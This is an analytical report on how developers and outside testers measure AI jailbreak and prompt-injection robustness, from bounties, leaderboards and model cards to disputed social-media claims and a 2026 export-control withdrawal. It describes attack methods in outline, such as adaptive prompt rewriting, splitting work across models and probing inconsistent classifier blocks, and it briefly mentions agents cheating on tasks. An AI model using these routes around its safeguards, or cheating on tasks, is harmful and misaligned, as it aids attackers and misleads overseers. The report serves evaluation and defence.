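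OpenAI measures prompt injection with GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. TechRepublic reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) that direct attacks through chat succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Hostile instructions in outside content succeeded much more often, at 3.77% on average for Sol, 3.32% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The rates for outside content are the relevant ones for anyone who wants to let an agent read email or web pages. OpenAI added these results to the card on 3 August, so the version available at the model's July launch did not include them.

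These numbers can't be ranked against Anthropic's because each company used different attackers and scenarios. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic's November card for Fable 5.2 still gives the subject its own section, according to Mowshowitz's outline.

### When the fallback model is the weak point

The June and September cards seem to contradict each other about coding. In June, Anthropic reported that Shade succeeded in 0.45% of attempts against Mythos 5. It reasoned that Fable 5 would inherit this resistance because the two share a model, and that the classifiers and the fallback would add more protection. In September, it reported a rate of 9.70% for Fable 5, more than 20 times as high.

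Most of the difference comes from which model answered. The June test measured Mythos 5 without Fable 5's classifiers. In September, Anthropic tested the public version, whose cyber classifier passes suspicious requests to Opus 4.8. The coding scenarios triggered the classifier so often that Opus 4.8 supplied 99% of Fable 5's valid responses and 95% of Fable 5.1's. Opus 4.8 is easier to fool with injected instructions, and in June Shade succeeded in about 7% of attempts against it.

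In the breakdown for Fable 5.1, most successful attacks came through a fallback model. The older attacker succeeded 9.77% of the time when Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5.1's place, but on none of the 369 requests Fable 5.1 answered itself. The stronger attacker also failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came through a fallback model.

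The cyber classifier, which protects third parties from malicious users, therefore made innocent users more vulnerable to prompt injection by handing the work to an older model. In an audit of the model's conduct, Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

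Anthropic tested the bare model in June to measure the model's own behaviour, which is impossible when a classifier intervenes. That works for research, but customers use the complete system, and the September results came from that system. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a change that made its earlier claim look wrong. It says it is now working on how the classifiers interact.

### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

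Even a test of the complete model and its safeguards can miss flaws in the software around them. CAISI's 2025 attack on ChatGPT Agent, which worked about 50% of the time, combined a prompt injection with two traditional software vulnerabilities.

According to OpenAI, a sophisticated attacker could have used the vulnerabilities CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent to take remote control and impersonate users on other websites they had logged in to. CAISI's team, which included specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents, used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find them.

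For an attack with several parts, 50% is a high rate. If the attack had four independent parts, each would have to work about 84% of the time. OpenAI doesn't break the result down by part, so outsiders can't tell which protection was weakest. If the attacker could make a second, independent attempt, the chance of succeeding at least once would rise to 75%.

An ordinary software flaw often has a precise location, which may be why OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Teaching a model to resist a whole class of hostile instructions takes much longer. Fixing one of the two vulnerabilities might have stopped this attack but left the agent just as easy to hijack, and OpenAI doesn't specify which part it repaired. Benchmarks like Gray Swan's would probably not have found the attack, because their simulated scenarios don't contain the flaws of a particular product. A developer releasing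 an agent therefore needs someone to attack the finished product as well as the model.

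## What it shows when testers find nothing

CAISI found a way into ChatGPT Agent, but many outside tests end without a successful attack. A null result may mean that the safeguards are strong, or that the testers were unskilled, were rushed, or looked in the wrong place.

The largest null result in Anthropic's recent cards comes from the bounty it ran with Gray Swan before releasing Claude Fable 5. Participants worked in Gray Swan's online arena through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and tried to get the models to complete offensive cyber tasks. By 5 June 2026, four days before the launch, the public contest on Opus 4.8 had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took roughly 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two task-specific ones. Both were on simpler tasks that defenders also have reason to do, and needed wording or software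 tailored to the task. The private contest, on Fable 5, drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

An average of 100 attempts an hour leaves 36 seconds for each. That is very little time for an attack on an agentic task, so either many attempts were quick or the estimate of hours is too low. At the same pace, the 2,000 private submissions would have taken only 20 hours. Private participants probably worked more slowly, but Anthropic does not report their hours.

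Anthropic lists several reasons for caution. The private contest lacked API access and rewinding, and its verification requirements and short run limited the number of attempts.

### How high the success rate could still be

Even if nobody succeeds in 2,000 attempts, the true success rate may be above zero. Suppose each attempt has the same probability p of working, independently of the others. The chance that all 2,000 fail is then (1 − p)^2000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, because with any higher value, 2,000 straight failures would be too surprising:

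(1 − p)^2000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.0015

The success rate could therefore be as high as 0.15% per attempt. A statistical shortcut called the "rule of three" puts this upper bound at about 3/n after n attempts with no successes.

A rate of 0.15% sounds negligible, but an attacker can try many times. At the upper bound, the chances of at least one success in 100 and in 1,000 attempts are:

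1 − (1 − 0.0015)^100 ≈ 14%

1 − (1 − 0.0015)^1000 ≈ 78%

The upper bound is the highest rate consistent with the result, and the true rate may be far lower. But the number of private submissions alone isn't enough to rule out a rate at which a persistent attacker would probably get through.

The public contest gives a tighter bound because it drew 50 times as many attempts. With two successes in 100,000 attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.0063% per attempt. At that rate, someone with 10,000 attempts would have a 47% chance of breaking at least one task. For universal jailbreaks, which had no successes, the upper bound is 0.003%. These bounds apply to Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not to Fable 5.

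The same method works for hours. If the time needed to find a universal jailbreak follows an exponential distribution, 1,000 hours without one imply an average of at least 1,000/3, or about 333 hours. Ten people each working a 40-hour week put in 400 hours. If the average is at that lower limit, they would have about a 70% chance of finding one that week. This would be a serious commitment of labor for a criminal group, but some groups could manage it.

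### Why the attempts are not independent

The formula treats 2,000 submissions as 2,000 independent chances, but many came from the same people. Anthropic doesn't give the number of participants. Suppose there were 20, each making 100 submissions, and that success depended on having the right idea. The contest would then be about as informative as 20 observations, and up to 14% of similar people could have an idea that works.

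Testers' skill also varies. If only 40 of the 2,000 submissions came from people as good as UK AISI's red-teamers, the upper bound for attackers of that quality is 7.2% per attempt. At that rate, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about half the time. The other 1,960 failures are still useful evidence about less skilled attackers, who are far more numerous.

Attackers also learn from their failures, so their chances of success can rise over time. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt its Firefox attack, and if it had stopped after two, it would probably have recorded only failures. The bounty's ban on rewinding slowed this learning because participants couldn't return to the point just before a block and change one thing.

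All these effects make 0.15% too low a bound for a skilled and persistent attacker. Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many people took part, how long each worked and how experienced they were.

### How rewards and rules shape the effort

When a bounty pays only for success, participants weigh the prize against their chance of winning it. Suppose the prize is $10,000, and a good tester expects a 2% chance of winning after 50 hours of work. The expected pay is $200, or $4 an hour, so most people with those skills would leave early or never start. A target that looks hard therefore attracts less effort, which makes a successful attack less likely and the target look even harder.

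Anthropic seems to have run into this problem. The private contest was so difficult that, to keep people engaged, the company continued it as red-teaming paid by the hour. Hourly pay gives testers a reason to continue after the obvious attacks have failed, though it pays the same regardless of the quality of their work. Hourly pay with a large bonus for success would probably work better than either alone. Anthropic's account of the bounty doesn't give the size of the rewards, so readers can't work out what an hour of effort was worth to a participant.

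The rules also determine which attacks are worth trying. Participants could use other AI models, but the tested model had to do all the key intellectual work. Without this rule, someone could have asked an unprotected model to write the ransomware and then claimed the prize. But the rule also gave participants little reason to try attacks that split that work between models. Trajectory Labs later obtained four exploits by combining harmless-looking material from Fable 5.1 with the work of a weaker model, and the bounty's rules would probably have disqualified those exploits.

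Participants also had to complete each task in a single run, although they could send several prompts during it. An attacker who spreads the work over many conversations faces different safeguards, including account monitoring, that the contest did not test.

If every task carries the same prize, people will start with the easiest. Both successes in the public contest were on simpler tasks. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 100,000 attempts went to each task, so the hardest tasks may have received very few.

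### The smaller null results

Anthropic also reports three smaller tests, each of which rules out something different.

10a Labs spent 20 hours trying established jailbreak techniques on the ransomware task, without success. Dividing 20 by three gives a lower limit of about seven hours for the average time a similar team would need. Fable 5's safeguards could therefore still be ones that such a team would usually break within a working day. But the result makes it unlikely that established techniques work quickly on this task, which matters because most would-be extortionists would start with them.

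ALICE could not get Opus 4.8 to complete any of the tasks it was given, but it noticed inconsistent blocking of marginal dual-use requests. That observation may be more useful than the null result, because an attacker can compare a blocked request with a very similar one that was allowed and learn which wording gets through. Some inconsistency is natural near the edge of a classifier's safety margin. Anthropic doesn't report how many hours ALICE worked, so readers can't calculate a limit like the one for 10a Labs.

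An unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5, and none got it to help with single-turn requests about planning attacks, developing exploits or evading security software. The partner considered Fable 5's cyber safeguards the most robust of any model it had tested. This is good evidence that the safeguards work against attackers who make the least effort, copying a prompt from a website and pasting in a question.

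The failure of all 30 jailbreaks is much weaker evidence about other public jailbreaks. If the 30 were a random sample, up to about 10% of the rest could still work. The real share could be higher if the partner chose well-known jailbreaks, because developers are most likely to have trained their safeguards against those.

Fixed prompts are also the attacks these models resist best. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports the results of four families of automated attack on the two models, run with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way almost always failed. Most of the successes came from adaptive attacks, which revise the prompt repeatedly. A test of 30 ready-made jailbreaks includes no adaptive attacks.

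### What the testers did not try

A null result applies only to the areas that testers attacked. The bounty and the three smaller tests all concerned cybersecurity, so they provide no evidence about Fable 5's biology safeguards, which use different classifiers.

Coverage was incomplete within cybersecurity too. Anthropic's test tasks included exploiting vulnerabilities, developing ransomware and worms, and compromising a target system. Its later post on the safeguards gives a much longer list of what the classifiers should block, including sabotage of power and water systems, attacks on the routing and naming systems that keep the internet running, and unauthorised work on telecom networks or payment systems. Anthropic's description of the test tasks mentions none of these. The classifiers may well catch them, because an attack on a power company uses many of the same techniques as an attack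 on any other company, but the published tests don't establish that.

By design, the cyber classifiers don't cover some harmful uses. The same post lists fraud and scams that involve no malware, evasion of anti-bot checks, and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these activities and doesn't consider others harmful. A fraudster may therefore never encounter the safeguards that the bounty participants attacked, so the participants' failure is no reason to expect the fraudster to fail.

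Anthropic also doesn't report which languages the bounty participants used, so readers can't tell whether anyone tried one that the classifier handles poorly. Its ordinary tests of harmful requests are in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, which leaves out Spanish, Portuguese and many other languages.

The bounty also covered only Claude Code inside Gray Swan's arena, but customers use Claude through the API, the chat app and other companies' cloud services too. Since Anthropic's system prompts and classifier settings vary between products, an attack that fails in one may work in another.

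The developer could show these gaps in a grid, with task types down the side, products and languages across the top, and the number of attempts in each cell. Readers could then see whether 100,000 attempts covered the whole grid or were concentrated in a few cells.

### Null results that later attacks called into question

Before the launch on 9 June, UK AISI had already found a jailbreak that undercut the unnamed partner's 0% result. Another bypass emerged within three days of the launch. Amazon researchers' prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its post on redeploying the model, Anthropic treats this as a minor jailbreak that reached only into the safety margin.

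The Amazon finding is consistent with the bounty's headline result, since the technique was not universal and Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 on 30 June. But the finding reveals a gap in the bounty's design. To win, participants had to get the model to finish an offensive task, such as exploiting a vulnerability. A technique that mainly produced a list of vulnerabilities would probably not have counted, so participants had no reason to look for one or submit it. Even with many more attempts, the contest could still have missed this weakness.

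Hall (2026) also challenges the null results in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*. Hall writes for 0DIN, which runs its own bounty programme for AI jailbreaks. 0DIN tried jailbreaks it already knew about on Fable 5, and 11 worked on the first day. It regards 11 as a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to the model before testing was complete.

This result and the unnamed partner's 0% from 30 public jailbreaks can both be correct, although they look incompatible. 0DIN may have used techniques that people had reported to it privately, and the partner tested only cyber requests. A jailbreak that gets around the model's refusals only on other subjects would add to 0DIN's count without affecting the partner's.

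0DIN's counts for earlier models also suggest real improvement, with 130 working jailbreaks on Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. The drop to 11 on Fable 5 probably overstates the improvement, because testing of that model ended early and people had had more time to develop jailbreaks against the older ones. A technique designed for Opus 4.7 is also more likely to work on that model. Still, an attacker needs only one working jailbreak, and 11 were available without any new research.

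### Null results for later models

Anthropic also commissioned outside tests for Claude Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in September. The table compares these tests with those for Fable 5.

| Testers | Fable 5 (June 2026) | Opus 5 (July 2026) | Fable 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty participants | About 100,000 public attempts on Opus 4.8, two task-specific jailbreaks; 2,000 private submissions on Fable 5, no successes | No bounty reported in the robustness section | No bounty reported in the robustness section |
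| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting one attack and about five trying an automated technique; a Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, on Opus 4.8 | About 100 hours; one task completed | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests; no complete exploit from the model alone |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one task; no success | About 16 hours, plus an automated attacker; no success | Over 6,700 prompts; nothing that could serve as a weapon |
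| Gray Swan's automated attacker | Not reported in the robustness section | 150 attempts per task; no success | Useful answers to 2 of 200 questions; no working exploits in 24 code scenarios |

The later tests involved far fewer attempts and hours than the public bounty, but they had some advantages. A specialist who spends 100 hours on a problem probably learns more than hundreds of strangers who each spend a few minutes on it. The later tests also targeted the new models rather than a stand-in, although the Opus 5 testers worked on an earlier snapshot. Anthropic is confident that the results represent the final model, because its safeguards generally work the same way across snapshots.

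Gray Swan made 150 attempts per task on Opus 5 and all of them failed, which puts an upper bound of about 2% on the success rate per attempt for any one task. At that rate, 150 new attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success, so an automated attacker could plausibly get a different result by running the same test again. Pooling the attempts across all tasks would give a much lower bound, but it assumes that every task is equally hard.

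Anthropic also used the same example tasks for Opus 5 as for Fable 5, and Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs worked on them again for Fable 5.1. Reusing tasks makes models easier to compare, but it also makes each new null result a little less informative, because the developer has had longer to study attacks on those tasks and train its classifiers against them. Gray Swan's September test is valuable because the firm wrote its own tasks.

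In that test, Gray Swan's attacker put 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions to Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that the attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. If the harmful questions were a fair sample, the attacker could still succeed on up to 3% of similar ones. In the code scenarios, the attacker got the model to identify known vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that triggered them. Anthropic's policy now permits both, so neither counts as a failure. Part of the difference between June and September therefore comes from this policy change, and the jailbreak counts in the two cards are not directly comparable.

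The exact wording of these claims also matters. For Opus 5, Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs found no "new universal jailbreak strategies". Read literally, this leaves open whether an old strategy still worked. The wording is probably just loose, but "no universal jailbreak", the phrase Anthropic used for Fable 5.1, would have ruled that out.

Anthropic states that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for any of its main models since July, including Claude Opus 5.5. Hired testers would have trouble finding one under the company's draft scale. One of its four criteria is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, and a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero. A powerful universal jailbreak that a hired tester reported only to Anthropic would therefore start with no points on that criterion, whereas Anthropic's own example of a critical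 jailbreak is easy to discover. Anthropic can raise the final grade at its discretion, but "no universal jailbreak" is the more informative null result for judging a release.

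## Comparing a card with tests the developer did not commission

When Anthropic reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak of its model, readers can't tell whether a rival's model would have resisted the same attacks as well. Developers mostly compare a new model with their own older ones, using their own tests. Several outside groups now run the same attacks on many companies' models, so readers can check a card against their results. The outside results are sometimes more favorable to a developer than its own card, and they can conflict with each other.

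### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues gathered 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted most of them, because developers tend to block the exact wording of a popular attack. A program combined the blocks at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team then sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models through their APIs.

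An attack had to pass three rounds to count as universal. First it had to work on at least four of eight harmful requests in a domain, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of the domain's full set of 72.

The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the red-teamer's included 385 and 231, respectively. Neither set contained any for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

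FAR.AI converts these counts into dollars in two ways. The simpler is to divide the cost of the random search by the number of jailbreaks it found, which gives about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it. FAR.AI therefore also models an attacker who tries each attack on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half work, and runs the survivors on about 100 requests to make sure they are reliable. The expected cost is roughly:

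price per attempt × attacks tried before one succeeds × attempts per attack

The calculation gives a higher cost if the successful attacks are near-copies of one another, because the attacker then has fewer separate ideas to find by chance. The table shows the results for this attacker.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
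| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI reports "over $14,200" when it found no universal jailbreak. After 1,000 failures, the rule of three puts the share of attacks that could still work at no more than about 0.3%. FAR.AI uses a limit of this kind to estimate the minimum average cost of a search, though a lucky attacker might pay less. The figure is the same wherever the search failed, so it doesn't indicate whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

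FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says costs vary more than a hundredfold, but it compares the $58 average with the $14,200 minimum, which were calculated differently. In the table, the two strongest models cost at least 139 times as much to break as Grok 4.5 for chemical threats and at least 69 times as much for cyber. The announcement also puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards at $24, apparently because it uses the simple average. Its claim that $58 bought an attack that worked "across every domain we tested" is hard to reconcile with the full report, in which Grok 4.5 had no universal biology jailbreak.

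Grading errors may partly explain why xAI and Google appear to have done well in biology. FAR.AI used three automated graders and counted a response as a jailbreak only if it passed all three. When its team checked 600 responses by hand, they found that the graders had missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology, compared with 11% in cyber. If the graders missed a third of the successes for every biology attack, one that worked on all 72 requests would have scored about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate is uncertain because the sample contained only 60 real biology jailbreaks. xAI probably made some progress, since FAR.AI used the same method to find ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3.

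FAR.AI is open about the limits of its test, which used only fixed attacks, not adaptive ones. The test covered chat answers rather than agentic tasks and did not directly check whether the answers were accurate. The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they exclude the attacker's time and the cost of replacing banned accounts, so most people would pay more. An expert might pay less, since 77% of the red-teamer's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones.

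Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results are not "a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because jailbreaks differ in severity. FAR.AI agrees that its test is not comprehensive. Shah's point about severity has some merit, since the team chose realistic harmful requests over worst-case ones. But it doesn't explain why two competitors withstood the same attacks on the same requests.

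FAR.AI has also worked with one of the companies it ranks. Its *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes testing GPT-5 with OpenAI to improve the model's safeguards. This probably did not affect the ranking, since Anthropic's model did equally well, but readers should know about such ties.

### Newer models and other ways of counting

All four models in the table now have successors, and a company's position can change quickly. In August, *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026), from F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, ranked Fable 5 highest for security and Grok 4.5 lowest, which agrees with FAR.AI's results. But in F5 Labs' live rankings, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High is now third, behind two Claude models. If F5's test is a fair guide, xAI has improved its safeguards a great deal, and the July results for Grok 4.5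 would be a poor basis for judging Grok 4.7.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers models released as recently as November. In its chemical and biological weapons tests, Gray Swan attacks 54 models with single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks and reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. It keeps the test items private so they don't end up in training data.

| Model | Chemical: chance of a break per attempt | Biological: chance of a break per attempt |
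|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A break rate of a few percent doesn't mean a model has a universal jailbreak. Gray Swan's rate counts every successful attack, whereas FAR.AI counts only techniques that reach its 75% threshold. Fifty techniques that each work occasionally would raise Gray Swan's figure but leave FAR.AI's at zero.

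This difference can reverse a ranking. *LLM rankings*, from the jailbreak bounty company 0DIN, lists GPT-5.4 as the most vulnerable model, with 36% of 1,385 known attacks succeeding, followed by Grok 4.20 at 34%. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the next model in OpenAI's series. OpenAI may have improved its safeguards between the two versions, but a third of 0DIN's attacks could also succeed against a model without any single technique reaching FAR.AI's threshold.

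Gray Swan also runs public contests. In a November contest on 24 models, GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest break rate, at 0.3% of attempts, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 11.4%. Contest rates average over people of very different ability. In one set of results on the tracker, 2.8% of 5.7 million messages produced a break, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants achieved one. A skilled attacker's rate is therefore probably well above the published average.

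The tracker also measures behavior unrelated to jailbreaks. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. In a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8% of runs, but a model that rarely cheats can still give dangerous help to a persistent attacker.

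Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the company's Safety Index on 1 December. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, including offensive hacking, self-harm, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. A model fails when it does not refuse a harmful request. Artificial Analysis built one of the five component tests to find out whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques, so that test is the best one to compare with a card's red-teaming results.

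The overall score also rewards models for answering harmless requests, although refusing harmful ones counts for more, so it can hide large differences in safety. Suppose refusals of harmful requests made up two-thirds of the score. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 92.7, the same as a model that refused 90% and answered 98%. But the second model would fail to refuse harmful requests ten times as often. Decision-makers should look at the refusal rate for harmful requests separately.

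Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. This fairly represents what an attacker would face, but a gap between an open and a closed model reflects the classifiers as well as the models' training.

None of these groups is entirely separate from the industry. Anthropic has hired Gray Swan to test its models, and Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both build models, to develop the list of risks behind its index. "Independent" in a headline may mean only that nobody paid for that test.

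### How much depends on the grader

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides an unusually direct check on the effect of grading. This is the Italian study in which fixed disguises almost never worked against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Its strongest attack used another AI model to write several versions of a prompt, keep the most promising and rewrite those. That attack succeeded on 6.1% of the 7,826 harmful requests against Fable 5 and 11.5% against Opus 4.8.

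In the June version, a jailbreak counted if two of three AI judges rated the response as harmful. Franco's revised version requires four out of five. The revision also pools the strongest attack with a simpler one based on persuasion. By the June counts, the two attacks together succeeded 3.3% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.6% against Opus 4.8. Under the stricter rule, the rates are 2.7% and 5.8%. Fable 5 still has the lower rate, but about a fifth of the apparent jailbreaks no longer count.

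What counts as an "attempt" varies just as much. One of Franco's methods uses up to 96 prompts on a single request (12 rounds in eight parallel streams), all of which count as one attempt. In Gray Swan's contests, an attempt is one message. Franco's 6.1% for Fable 5 and Gray Swan's 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon therefore don't show that the two models are equally robust.

Franco concludes that even the best models are "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". That is true if the attacker will accept any harmful output, because a campaign of this size produces hundreds. But an attacker who needed one particular answer would usually have failed, since even the strongest attack on Fable 5 left about 94% of requests unanswered.

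### Setting the outside results beside the cards

Franco and Anthropic both found that Fable 5's cyber protections are much stronger than Opus 4.8's. Franco's strongest attack succeeded on 0.4% of cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 and 11.4% of those to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's automated attacker, which had to complete whole tasks, succeeded about 5% of the time against Fable 5 and about 57% against Opus 4.8. Similar findings from such different methods are good evidence of a real improvement.

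Franco's results also fit Anthropic's account of where the improvement came from. Franco attacked the models through a hosted service that may have been running some of the production safeguards, though the study did not set out to model all of them. Since the model underneath Fable 5 is no better than Opus 4.8 at refusing malicious coding requests, Fable 5's near-zero attack success rate in cybersecurity is hard to explain unless Anthropic's cyber classifiers were active. In child safety, which those classifiers don't cover, the same attack succeeded on 13.7% of requests. The study can't confirm Anthropic's claims about biological weapons, which none of its ten categories covers.

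Fable 5.1 did worse in Franco's outside test than in Anthropic's card. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5 against its automated attacker. In Franco's revised version, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 8.2% of the time, which is three times the rate for Fable 5 and also higher than the rate for the older Opus 4.8. Both results could be correct if Fable 5.1 became weaker mainly outside cybersecurity, because Anthropic's attacker had only cyber tasks. Anthropic also loosened some of its cyber rules for the new model, so it may now allow some answers that Franco's judges count as harmful. Someone deciding on Fable 5.1 should ask for Franco's results by category before relying on either average.

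The GPT-5.6 Sol card reports more worrying results than FAR.AI's tests do. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its cyber tests, while FAR.AI found none. OpenAI's repairs before launch may partly explain the difference. The larger reason is probably that UK AISI could adapt its attacks and see how the safeguards responded, while FAR.AI sent fixed prompts through an ordinary API. FAR.AI's result is good evidence about attackers who recombine public techniques, but a reader who saw only its leaderboard would underestimate what expert attackers could do.

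A developer's own test can also be stricter than an outsider's. Opus 4.8 gave harmful responses to 2.5% of the ordinary, non-jailbreak requests in Anthropic's single-turn tests. In Franco's June version, fixed disguises worked on the same model only 0.18% of the time. Disguising requests would not normally cut the rate of harmful responses 14-fold, so it is more likely that Anthropic chose harder borderline requests, that its grader counted more responses as harmful, or that some disguises garbled the question.

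OpenAI states in its card that GPT-6.2 Astra is easier to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. This is consistent with Gray Swan's low break rates for GPT-6.2 Astra, because the table above compares the model with two other new models, not with its predecessor. To measure the decline in jailbreak resistance, a reader would need Gray Swan's rates for both Astra models from the same edition of the test.

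Gray Swan's 2.9% break rate in biology is also compatible with the 100% refusal rate that SecureBio measured with production safeguards on, because SecureBio's fixed benchmark did not test resistance to jailbreaks.

### Jailbreaks announced on social media

People who announce a jailbreak on social media usually post a few successful screenshots and leave out how many attempts failed. Shortly after Fable 5's release in June 2026, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny described a method that used several AI agents. Pliny's screenshots showed answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also posted what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt.

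Anthropic replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Pliny had coaxed the model past its conversational refusals, but this does not switch off the separate classifiers. Anthropic called susceptibility to such coaxing a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. It also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

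The distinction between refusals and classifiers is sound. The answers that did not come from Fable 5 may have come from Opus 4.8, the fallback model, since a screenshot of a Fable 5 conversation can show the older model's output. A dangerous answer from Opus 4.8 would still be a failure of the product, but it would not be a new danger, because that model was already available.

Outsiders have mostly Anthropic's word that the content was harmless. Anthropic has the usage records and a commercial interest in the answer, while Pliny had a reputation to maintain. SecurityWeek does not mention any outside expert who checked the answers. An expert would need the complete conversation, a record of which model wrote each reply, and enough detail to compare the answers with web search results to settle a dispute like this. Someone else should also be able to repeat the attack on requests that the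 claimant did not choose.

A jailbreak claim without this evidence is a reason to test the model, and the test may or may not find jailbreaks. Penligent's *Grok 4.5 Jailbreak Exposes the Limits of AI Safety Guardrails* reports that Pliny made a similar claim about Grok 4.5 within hours of its release on 8 July. FAR.AI tested both models the following week and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 but none for Fable 5. Because FAR.AI used its own attacks, its results neither confirmed nor refuted Pliny's claims, but they showed a difference between the models that readers could hardly have inferred from the two announcements.

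Researchers who want a developer to check a finding don't always have a good way to report it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* notes that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open than most. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may warn other affected companies. But the programme doesn't pay researchers and covers only cybersecurity, so Pliny's answers on chemistry and explosives would have fallen outside it.

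## How serious a jailbreak is: the withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Most reported jailbreaks lead to an online argument or a quiet fix. But in June 2026, one led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone. Anthropic and the government then had to agree on how serious the jailbreak was, without a shared way to measure it.

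### From launch to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, on Tuesday, 9 June. By Friday, US officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The Commerce Department responded with export controls, which restrict who may receive or use a technology. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), Anthropic had to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Tom's Hardware notes that this included Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

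The department had never used these powers on an AI model before, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation and advises companies to consider whether they need a way to determine their AI users' nationality.

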